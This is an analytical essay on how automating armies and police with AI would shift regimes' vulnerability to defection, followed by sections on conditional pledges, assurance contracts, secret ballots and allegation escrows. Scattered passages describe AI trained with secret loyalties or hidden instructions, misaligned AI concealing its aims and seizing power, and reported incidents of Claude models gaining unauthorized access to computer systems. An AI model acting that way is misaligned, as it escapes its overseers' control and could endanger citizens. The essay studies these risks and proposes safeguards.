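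Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. If such systems needed no more computing power than a human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Forethought also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It stresses that all of this goes far beyond today's AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments that keep people in charge to lose ground gradually to those that do not, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

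The two works differ most on who would end up in control. Forethought fears that AI enforcers would obey one person. A soldier's loyalty has to be earned and can lapse, but a developer could train an AI to put a president's orders above everything else, or secretly train it to obey the developer. Kulveit and colleagues think power might instead pass to the AI systems themselves. Either outcome would leave a minister with little influence.

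Both works also explain why people might not react in time. Forethought expects armies to adopt autonomous weapons quickly for fear that a rival will do so first, and to relax safeguards in a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which removes obstacles to replacing more workers.

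### A hundred units of force

Automation would change the share of human enforcers who must defect to bring down a regime. Suppose a regime has 100 equally strong units of force and needs more than 60 to hold the country, so it falls if 40 defect. Some of the units are machines that always obey.

| Share of force automated | Human units left | Share of human enforcers who must defect |
|---|---|---|
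| 0 | 100 | 40% |
| 25% | 75 | 53% |
| 50% | 50 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 100% |
| 70% | 30 | No defection is enough |

Automating the first quarter of enforcers raises the required share by 13 points, and automating the second quarter raises it by 27. The early steps therefore look harmless, and the later ones come when resisting is already hard.

The regime is safe well before the last row if the enforcers have to guess what their colleagues will do. Suppose each has the same stakes as the minister in the cabinet of ten, gaining 6 if a defection succeeds and losing 4 if it fails. In a global game with very precise private signals, people with these stakes bring down any regime that needs fewer than 60 per cent of them to defect. Automating one-third of this regime's force raises the share of human enforcers who must defect to 60 per cent. When between one-third and 60 per cent of the force is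 automated, the remaining enforcers could still bring the regime down together, but each expects too few of the others to try.

Machines would also affect which side the remaining officers choose. In Singh's account of coups, officers join whichever side they expect to win, so a block of units that is certain to fight for the ruler gives everyone a reason to expect him to win. A few such units could decide a crisis, so an army need not be fully automated to be dangerous. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The danger may therefore depend on how much of the force near the palace is automated.

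### Who could still refuse

An automated force still needs people to build the machines, supply chips and ammunition, make repairs and give instructions. If 70 of the 100 units in the example are machine units, the regime still falls when all 30 human units defect and technicians stop 10 of the machine units. With no human units, 40 of the 100 machine units would have to stop.

Far fewer people would be involved, however. Suppose a human unit has 1,000 soldiers and a machine unit needs 20 people to keep it running. Before automation, 40,000 of 100,000 soldiers have to defect, while after complete automation 800 of 2,000 technicians would be enough, if each can stop only their own machines. A ruler can pay 2,000 people very well and have all of them watched. But they may find it easier to agree than 100,000 soldiers would, and each of them matters more to the result, so each has less reason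 to free ride.

Technicians would also decide whether to obey under different conditions from soldiers. A soldier can see whom he is about to shoot, and his refusal takes effect at once, whereas a technician may not know what his machines are doing that day, and drones keep flying for a while after he stops servicing them. Engineers can find work abroad more easily than soldiers, so those most likely to refuse may resign instead of resisting. Foreign suppliers of chips or software could also refuse, and a ruler cannot arrest them.

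By late 2026, no country was known to have replaced a large share of its soldiers or police with autonomous machines. In February, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the weapons used in Ukraine were partially autonomous, and that the most advanced AI was not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The American armed forces were then using Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Most of this work is done by staff officers, who do not face crowds.

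Police forces have automated searching more than arresting. Facial recognition can find a protester in a crowd, but an officer still has to detain him. Real regimes are therefore close to the first row of the example. AI has given them better information and planning, and Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition hired somewhat fewer people, but regimes still have enforcers who could refuse an order.

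### Would the machines obey?

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be loyal to leaders by default, because armies and courts will examine them closely and many people will want them to follow the law. But a head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to demand that weapons obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival country. Its officials train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots later receive some illegal orders and obey them.

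A machine can also be unreliable without being disloyal. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. At a hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one federal judge called such a model "unpredictable" and another called it a "black box". An AI agent that breaks into a computer system is exceeding its authority, but that is weak evidence about whether it would refuse to shoot protesters. Soldiers tend to refuse because they recognize the victims or expect the ruler to lose, and neither reason applies to a software fault.

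In the example, random faults would help the opposition only slightly. If one machine in ten fails at any time, the regime must automate about 67 per cent of its force, instead of 60, to survive the defection of every human enforcer. Faults that all the machines share are much more dangerous to the regime, because copies of one model are likely to fail in the same way on the same day, and an opponent who finds the fault could stop them all.

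Replacing human enforcers with AI could make autocrats less secure. Plotters in a human army have to coordinate, and the difficulty of doing so helps protect the ruler, but somebody who controls the software of an AI force does not face that difficulty. An engineer who has hidden an instruction in the code, or a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the network, could turn the whole force against him at once. Forethought describes both routes, secret loyalties and hacking, and says that AI could help someone seize power in an autocracy as well as in a democracy. The ruler then faces a new version of the guardianship dilemma, with programmers in place of generals, and he is unlikely to be able to check their work himself.

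The ruler may not be safe even if the developers are loyal. If they have failed to give the AI systems the aims they intended, and the systems hide this, Forethought expects that a coup might succeed temporarily before the AI takes power for itself. Kulveit and colleagues would probably say that AI could replace the ruler as well as his soldiers, since governments that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that wait for a human to make them.

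These arguments cast more doubt on the claim that a particular ruler would be safe than on the claim that citizens would lose influence. An engineer who overthrew a president by taking over his robots would not need human soldiers either. A ruler could reduce the danger by buying several unconnected systems and keeping some human guards to watch them, as rulers have long divided their armies, but he would then give up part of what he hoped to gain by automating.

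### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department had used Claude for national security work, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the contract terms had always prohibited both uses. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two.

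| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree |
| 27 February | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces that he is designating the company a supply-chain risk and bars military contractors from doing business with it |
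| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, because the designation rests on two laws |
| 26 March | The California judge temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California judge, Rita Lin, rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the department by two votes to one |
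| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Amodei accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI could endanger soldiers and civilians and lacked the judgement that trained troops show every day. He offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

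The department held that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the government argued that the restrictions left it uncertain how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. It also said it had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of the company's views on AI safety. The argument about who should decide has some force in a democracy, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a supplier.

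Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce the limits technologically and could not directly see how the department used its models. In 2025 a Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but it was the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Lin concluded that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, although the department was free to choose another supplier.

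The Washington court reached the opposite result under the other law. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The court had said in April that it would not lightly override the department's judgement during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

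The rulings left the department able to remove Claude from its own systems, while its contractors could use Claude for other work. On 18 November, Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government had urged the full court not to rehear the case. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

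The department asked only for lawful uses, so the dispute is not evidence that anyone planned to use Claude to stay in power. But it does show that one supplier's refusal may achieve little. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the department had agreed to use AI from eight other technology companies in its classified systems. A refusal would have had much more effect if most of those companies had joined it, but each could gain business by not joining, like the law firms that tried to take Paul Weiss's clients.

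Anthropic also gained users after it refused. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the announcements, and some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT because its maker, OpenAI, had made a deal with the department. Anthropic said its annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. It also told the courts that the designation could cost it billions of dollars. Both claims may be true, since nobody knows how fast its revenue would have grown without the designation. A supplier with many private customers can refuse a government more easily than one that sells only weapons.

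### AI bound to the law

Forethought proposes that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or with inserting secret loyalties. It also proposes that developers publish how they intend their models to behave, and let independent groups test whether they do and look for hidden loyalties. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants security inside AI companies to be strong enough to stop their own executives.

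If it worked, such a rule could be a stronger check than human conscience. Suppose 60 per cent of the force in the example consists of law-bound machines, and the ruler orders it to arrest the parliament. All 60 machine units refuse at once, and he falls even though no human has defected. The machines have no coordination problem because they do not wait to see what others will do. If everyone knows about the rule in advance, the human enforcers can also count on the machines to refuse, so they run less risk if they refuse too.

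Using several suppliers limits the damage if one of them breaks the rule. Suppose three companies each supply 20 of the 60 machine units. If two companies' machines refuse, the regime falls without any human defection. If only one company's machines refuse, half of the human enforcers must also refuse for the regime to fall. An engineer who hid an instruction in one company's code would control 20 units instead of 60. In this example, that is too few to hold the country, though it might be enough to seize a capital.

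The hardest problem is deciding what the law requires during a crisis. In Seoul in December 2024, a machine at the gates of the National Assembly would have had a formal declaration of martial law from the president and a decree banning political activity. Human soldiers could hesitate without settling the legal question. Developers could train machines to stand still whenever the law is in doubt, which would have helped that night. But anyone able to create legal doubt could then paralyse a lawful government, and a general would see the machines' inaction as the unexpected shutdown that Judge Katsas described.

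Law-bound machines would also enforce laws that a ruler has changed in his own favour. A machine that obeyed Tajikistan's constitution would have accepted President Rahmon's exemption from term limits, since a referendum had approved it. Gradual entrenchment mostly works through votes, appointments and new laws, so this proposal protects against it much less well than against a self-coup. Amodei objects to "any lawful use" on similar grounds, since an act may be lawful merely because legislators have not yet considered it.

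Someone also has to keep the rule in force. Forethought notes that today's military AI only follows instructions, with its human operators responsible for legality, and that commanders may not want machines that can judge an order illegal. It accepts that a leader could remove many safeguards on his way to power, but expects that he could not remove some of them alone, such as those a supplier enforces technically. Anthropic did not enforce its limits technically, and the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to make the company drop them.

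### While there is still time

Enforcers and officials who expect machines to replace them have a reason to act while the ruler still needs them. Suppose the regime in the example automates 10 units a year. The share of human enforcers who must defect rises from 40 per cent at the start to 50 per cent after two years, 67 per cent after four and 100 per cent after six. With the stakes used earlier, fear that others will not follow leaves no real chance of success from some point in the fourth year, two years before defection would fail even if every human enforcer joined.

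Each enforcer may still prefer to wait. Suppose an officer values his post at 10 and thinks a joint move against the ruler has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, he keeps his post. If it fails, he loses the post and receives a punishment he values at −4. Joining is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. Waiting is worth 10 times his chance of being spared replacement, so he waits if he thinks that chance is above 30 per cent. If the ruler announces that he will replace 60 per cent of his officers, without saying which, each has a 40 per cent chance of being spared, and they all wait.

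If they make a mistake, it is to assume that the 40 per cent who remain are safe. The ruler no longer needs them once the machines can control the country alone, and Forethought points out that he could then replace even the people who helped him take power. Generous pensions for those who leave early have the same problem. Officers can rely on such a promise only to the extent that they can punish the ruler for breaking it, and they give up that power by accepting. Some officials in past purges also wrongly expected to be spared, but an official whom Stalin dismissed had a human successor, who could in turn become a threat.

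A patient ruler can stop recruiting and let machines replace soldiers as they retire. Nobody is dismissed, so no one has a personal grievance, and the people who would have refused an order never join the army. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in the economy, where people and companies stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, well before it does so. After twenty years of this, a country might have few officers with the experience to run an army without the machines.

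Each step toward automation also has an innocent explanation. Machines can spare soldiers' lives, and a rival country may be building them too, so an officer who objects looks unpatriotic or worried about his job. He could object more easily if there were a widely recognized public limit, like the one on presidential terms. A cap on the number of armed machines under one person's command could serve this purpose, but outsiders can count a president's years in office much more easily than they can count his drones or find out who controls their software.

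## Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a pledge to act that binds only if a stated number of other people make it. Officers who expect machines to replace them could use such pledges to stop waiting for one another to act. A person who signs one may still suffer for signing, but he won't act alone.

### Ten citizens and a pledge

In Kuran's example of a country with ten citizens, whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent, only the first dissents when people act one by one, because the second and third each wait for the other.

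Suppose an organizer instead collects signatures for a pledge to protest on the same day if at least three people sign. The second and third citizens can now sign, because the pledge takes effect only if each of them will have two others protesting with him. They and the first citizen make three, and their protest brings out the fourth, then the fifth, and so on up to the ninth. Open opposition rises from one person to nine, although nobody's private preference or threshold has changed.

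The organizer has to choose the number without knowing the thresholds, and some numbers fail.

| Signatures required | Citizens willing to sign | Open dissenters in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

A pledge to protest once two people sign would fail because only the first citizen would join a protest that small. A pledge that requires ten signatures would also fail because one citizen will never sign. If the third citizen's threshold were 30 percent, a pledge that requires three signatures would fail too, and the organizer would need four. She could avoid guessing by letting each signer write down his own threshold, but the list would then show the police who is boldest.

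### Assurance contracts

Economists have studied pledges of this kind as a way to pay for public goods, such as streetlights, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. In an assurance contract, contributors pay only if contributions reach a stated total. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a river. The table shows what one resident gains under four rules the mayor might announce. The payment of 20 is invented, and the other figures are Tabarrok's.

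| Mayor's rule | Others stay home: she helps | Others stay home: she stays home | Others help: she helps | Others help: she stays home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| The same, and if someone is missing, those who came get 20 | 20 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Without a rule, she fears wasting her effort and is also tempted to free ride. If work starts only when enough people come, she no longer has the fear of wasted effort, which is part of the coordination problem, but she still gains 50 by free riding. If work starts only when everyone comes, she can't free ride either, because nobody can stay home and still get a dike. But it is still an equilibrium for nobody to come, since one person's arrival changes nothing when the others are absent.

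The payment in the last row removes that equilibrium. She now does better by coming whatever the others do, so coming is her dominant strategy. Tabarrok calls the arrangement a dominant assurance contract. In theory the mayor never has to pay, because everyone comes.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, are more optimistic about plain refunds. In one of their examples, a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. It is an equilibrium for both to offer nothing, since neither gains by paying for the light alone. But neither would sensibly offer more than 0.6, so each can infer that the light needs more than 0.4 from her. A smaller offer is therefore pointless, and they end up with a light. Bagnoli and Lipman prove a similar result for larger groups, provided that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. They call this a very strong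 assumption, and it does not hold when people falsify their preferences.

When Tabarrok drops the assumption, his contract can fail too. In one example, people's values for the good are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a profit-maximizing organizer offers the contract to a large group. The group gets the good only half the time.

Laboratory results are encouraging, although participants do not risk punishment for signing. Tabarrok reported in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) that an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that refund bonuses increase the provision of public goods, and he says in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that later tests support this. He invented the contract and ran some of the tests. According to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, bonuses for early contributors worked best,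 but organizers had to pay bonuses about a third of the time.

### Pledges against a ruler

A mayor might sue a resident who signed a pledge and then stayed home, but no court will order a minister to join a coup. Whether he keeps his pledge depends on what he gains. In the cabinet of ten, if the plotters keep the vacant ministries, a signer will act when he expects the others to. The pledge therefore works without a court, as a focal point that leads each signer to expect the others to act.

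If everyone benefits from the leader's fall, the pledge holds with exactly six signatures, the number needed to remove him. With seven, each signer would rather be the one who doesn't take part, and if two signers stay out, the leader survives. An unenforced pledge can therefore solve the coordination problem, but it solves the free-rider problem only if the organizer collects no more signatures than needed.

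If a plot needs six of ten possible signatures and only six people sign, the ruler can stop it by bribing or arresting one of them. If all ten sign, he has to bribe or arrest five. Extra signatures protect the plot against the ruler but bring back free riding, and I know of no number that avoids both problems.

The ruler can also defeat a pledge by detaining the right person. If the police detain the first of Kuran's citizens, a pledge among the other nine fails because it is always one signature short, whatever number the organizer picks.

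Signing a pledge may itself be a crime. Suppose a minister gains 6 if the pledge reaches its number and the leader falls, and loses s if it falls short and the leader learns that he signed. He signs if he thinks the chance of success is above s/(6 + s). If the leader punishes signing as harshly as a failed coup, s is 4 and the minister needs a 40 per cent chance of success, the same as without a pledge. If s is 1, he needs only a 14 per cent chance. A pledge therefore helps only to the extent that signing is safer than acting, which is why organizers try to hide the names until enough people have signed.

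A refund bonus would have to exceed the punishment, and few of a ruler's opponents could afford one that large. The bonus would also attract the ruler's agents, who could sign for the money or to make the real signers overestimate their strength.

A public shortfall can do lasting damage. If a petition needs 1,000 signatures and gets 300, everyone learns that it fell short and that everyone else knows it. In Lohmann's account of protest, people judge a crowd against the size they expected. An organizer who announces a target of 1,000 sets that expectation, so 300 signatures can look weak when they might have looked impressive without a stated number.

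### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the AI company OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days.

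The employees' threat to leave depended on what the directors did, not on how many colleagues signed, so it was not a conditional commitment in the strict sense. Tech Monitor reported that they wrote only that they "may" leave. The public count of signatures still gave late signers some of the same assurance, because they knew many colleagues had already signed. The count was 505 in early news reports on Monday and grew by more than 240 that day.

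Signing was also fairly safe. The employees wrote that Microsoft had positions for all of them (Gulf News, *Reports said as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed*), so they would still have had work if the threat failed. They had a strong reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) considered that sale almost certain to fall through without him.

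How many employees would have left is uncertain, because the board gave way before anyone had to carry out the threat. Wccftech relays a Business Insider report in which a former employee called the move to Microsoft a bluff and others said they had felt pressure to sign. Once 700 people had signed, anyone who had not was conspicuous, so the last signatures are poor evidence of what those people wanted. Preference falsification can work against the people in charge as well as for them.

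### Letters about military AI, 2026

In February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous and almost 400 from Google employees. The signers asked both companies to refuse the Pentagon use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

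Reece (2026) quotes the signers' argument that the government's attempt to divide the companies would work only if "none of us know where the others stand". The signers were trying to create common knowledge, but they did not promise to do anything. The companies could have pledged to refuse if all the others did. By then, however, xAI had already reached an agreement with the Pentagon, so a pledge that depended on every company could not have worked.

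In April more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reports that about two-thirds gave their names. The passages quoted in Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* appeal to the company's values and contain no threats. Google still signed a deal for such work, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

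Google's employees had more success in 2018, when thousands petitioned against Project Maven, which used AI to improve drone strikes, and several quit. Google did not renew the contract. The resignations may have made the petition more credible, but Google also had less to fear from refusing then, before the government made an example of Anthropic.

Some employees acted without waiting for others. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory who had signed the April letter, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a BBC report of other recent resignations. People like Liguori have thresholds close to 0. A pledge to resign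 if 200 others did would have tested how many of the other signers had thresholds low enough to follow.

DeepMind's British staff moved closer to such a pledge when they voted by 98 per cent to join two unions, according to Stan (2026). Union members can make a strike conditional on enough of them voting for it, and British law gives strikers some protection from dismissal.

### Pledges among politicians

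Britain's Conservative Party had a conditional commitment in its rules. If 15 per cent of its members of parliament wrote to the chairman of a party committee asking for a vote of confidence in the leader, he had to hold one. He kept the count to himself, so members risked little by writing, even if too few others did.

In November 2018 Jacob Rees-Mogg gave up the protection of anonymity by publicly announcing his letter of no confidence in Theresa May. Some of his allies expected the 48 letters needed to force a vote within days, but they took almost four weeks to arrive, which made the rebels look weak. The rebels then needed 159 votes to remove her. May won in December by 200 to 117, and the rules protected her from another such vote for a year.

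A failed attempt to remove a leader can still weaken him. Boris Johnson survived a confidence vote in June 2022 by 211 to 148, which showed his ministers how many colleagues wanted him gone. A month later, after a new scandal, more than 50 ministers and aides resigned within about two days, and he announced that he would resign. They had made no pledge beforehand, but each resignation made the next one easier. Members of parliament who opposed Theresa May or Johnson risked losing promotion, whereas opponents of an entrenched ruler may risk prison.

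Kenya's opposition parties faced a more entrenched government. President Daniel arap Moi had won the 1992 and 1997 elections with well under half the vote because several opponents split the rest. In 2002 the constitution barred him from running again, and he backed Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor. The main opposition leaders then agreed to support a single candidate, Mwai Kibaki, who won about 62 per cent of the vote. Their pact was conditional, since giving up a candidacy made sense for each leader only if the others did the same.

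The partners had also signed a memorandum that promised Raila Odinga's party half the cabinet posts and Odinga the new office of prime minister. Once elected, Kibaki did not honour it, and by 2005 Odinga was campaigning against him. The leaders had kept the promises due before the election, while they still needed one another to win.

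## Revealing opposition in secret

A signed pledge leaves a list of names, and a ruler who finds it can use it to punish the signers. This happened in Venezuela on a scale large enough for economists to measure.

### The price of a signature

Venezuela's constitution lets voters recall a president after half his term if 20 per cent of the electorate petitions for it. Over 18 months from late 2002, opponents of President Hugo Chávez organized three petitions for a vote on removing him, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one. Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported Chávez, posted the signers' names on his website, saying this would let people check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. Chávez said on television that the name of anyone who signed would be "registered for history". A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not".

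The courts and the electoral council rejected the first two petitions against Chávez. Nearly 3.5 million people signed the third, and when the council questioned 1.2 million of the signatures, more than half of those signers confirmed theirs. Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004 with over 59 per cent, so the signers were probably not part of a majority that mostly hid its opposition.

After the vote, a program called Maisanta spread through government offices. It covered all 12.4 million registered voters. An official could type in a voter's identity-card number and see whether the voter had signed the third petition and whether they took part in certain social programmes.

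Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched the lists of signers to national household surveys. The gap in earnings between signers and non-signers hardly changed until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5 per cent relative to everyone else's, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points, or 1.3 in the journal version (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011). The loss fell on signers of the third petition, who earned 8 or 9 per cent less. People who had signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss, although Tascón's website had also published their names. The list that officials could search at their desks therefore seems to have done more harm than the list on the public website.

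Signers were better educated than other Venezuelans and already earned more, so a slump in their kinds of work could have caused the same fall. But non-signers with similar schooling or in similar jobs suffered no clear loss. This is good evidence that the list itself caused the fall, though Hsieh and colleagues could not observe any official using it. A government with AI surveillance might compile such a list without waiting for a petition.

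### The secret ballot

Before Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872, voters declared their choice aloud, and a landlord could evict a tenant who chose wrongly. The Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia had adopted the secret ballot in 1856. A secret ballot hides each vote but reveals the total. It also prevents a voter from proving how he voted, so nobody can reliably buy his vote or punish him for it. A list experiment also hides individual answers, but a national election counts every voter and makes the result widely known.

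A secret ballot protects people while they vote, but it does not ensure that the ruler will accept the result. In Chile's 1988 plebiscite, 56 per cent of voters refused General Augusto Pinochet another term. Before the government had conceded, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the opposition seemed to have won, and Pinochet had to accept the result. In Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, officials announced that Nicolás Maduro had won with about 51 per cent. Opposition volunteers had collected tally sheets from more than 80 per cent of the voting machines, and these gave his opponent about two-thirds of the vote. They published the sheets, which gave Venezuelans strong evidence of how many of them opposed Maduro. But the army's commanders, unlike Matthei, stayed with the ruler, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

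### When politicians vote in secret

Members of a ruling party have more to lose than ordinary voters if their leader learns what they think. In a few recorded cases, we can compare what politicians did openly with what they did in secret.

| Case | In the open | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, April 2013: Romano Prodi's candidacy for president | His party's electors approve it by acclamation | He gets 395 votes, about 100 fewer than the parties backing him hold |
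| United States, 2021: Liz Cheney's post as a Republican leader in the House, after she voted to impeach Donald Trump | Colleagues remove her by voice vote in May | Colleagues keep her by 145 to 61 in February |
| South Korea, December 2024: the impeachment of President Yoon | Seven members of his party say they will vote for it | At least 12 do |

The Italian case is the clearest, because the acclamation and the secret ballot took place on the same day. Cheney kept criticizing Trump between the two votes on her leadership post, so some of her colleagues may have changed their minds. The Korean case shows how a party can get around a ballot's secrecy. When Yoon's party walked out of the first impeachment vote, the members who left showed one another that they had not voted against him.

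Claims about American senators are much weaker evidence. In September 2019, as the House began its first impeachment inquiry into Trump, the Republican consultant Mike Murphy said a senator had told him that 30 Republican senators would vote against the president in a secret ballot. Jeff Flake, a Republican who had left the Senate that January, said at least 35 would. No secret ballot was held to test either figure. In the recorded votes, one Republican senator voted to convict Trump in 2020 and seven did in 2021.

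Fear may explain some of the difference. Senator Lisa Murkowski, one of the seven, said in April 2025 that "we are all afraid" and that retaliation was real. But Murphy and Flake both criticized Trump, and a senator who privately tells a critic of Trump that he would convict may also be falsifying his preference.

Citizens can vote in secret because they owe nobody an account of their ballots, but they need to know how their representatives voted to decide whether to re-elect them. A legislator could also use secrecy to help a ruler extend his term. Secret votes in a legislature are easiest to defend when they are about someone who could punish the legislators. The US Constitution lets a fifth of the members present demand a recorded vote, so 20 senators could have stopped a secret vote on Trump. In 1988 Italy's parliament ended most of its own secret votes, which members had used to defeat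 their governments' bills without answering for it.

### Information escrows

A secret ballot also needs someone with the authority to call it. People without that authority can use an information escrow, an intermediary who holds information and passes it on only under conditions set in advance (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012). The main example in their paper, *Information Escrows*, is sexual harassment, where a victim deposits a complaint with instructions to forward it only if at least one other person complains about the same man.

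The first person to accuse someone publicly may stand alone while the accused attacks her credibility, so many victims wait for someone else. An escrow discloses accusations only once enough people have deposited them, so nobody has to go first in public. Depositors also don't know whether others have come forward, which makes it harder to dismiss later complaints as copies of the first. Under a pledge, people instead agree to act if enough others do.

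Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge that some complaints will never be matched, and that some people who would have complained openly may deposit a complaint and wait instead. They therefore want depositors to keep the right to proceed without a match. They think escrows help most where too few victims report and several people know about the same wrongdoer. They also suggest escrows for whistle-blowers who report government misconduct.

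### Callisto

The American non-profit Callisto applies the idea to sexual assault among students. A student enters the state where the assault happened, an identifier for the perpetrator, such as a social-media account, and her own contact details. If someone else enters the same identifier, Callisto assigns lawyers who explain the students' options and can put them in touch with each other. According to Callisto, only the student who made an entry and, after a match, the assigned lawyer can read it.

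*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reported that an early version of Callisto served 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* says that over half a million students on 38 campuses had access by the end of the 2021–22 academic year. Callisto opened to every American college in autumn 2023, and its *YOU did this! SAAM 2025 Recap* (2025) reports accounts on 477 campuses.

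These figures measure access more than use. In Harris's *Interview with Tracy DeTomasi (Callisto)* (2023), Callisto's head said that about 15 per cent of the entries in its pilot had matched, but did not give the number of entries. Callisto's *Our Impact* mentions groups of three or more people who named the same perpetrator, again without totals. Arun and colleagues cite a finding that students who visited Callisto's website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not. That comparison proves little, since people who visit such a site are often already thinking about reporting.

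One student wrote that she had matched within months and then learned of several other victims of the same person. "We each wanted to report, but couldn't do it alone," she wrote. Callisto published her statement in an appeal for money, after announcing that it would probably have to close. An escrow may have to hold a report for years before a matching one arrives, so it needs an operator that can last that long.

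Callisto first sold its tool to the university offices that handle sex discrimination complaints, but survivors said they did not trust those offices. It now offers the tool directly to students.

### How to split a secret

A single operator can leak or give in to a threat. Arun and colleagues propose using several operators, preferably in different countries, so that no minority of them can learn who has filed a report or what it contains.

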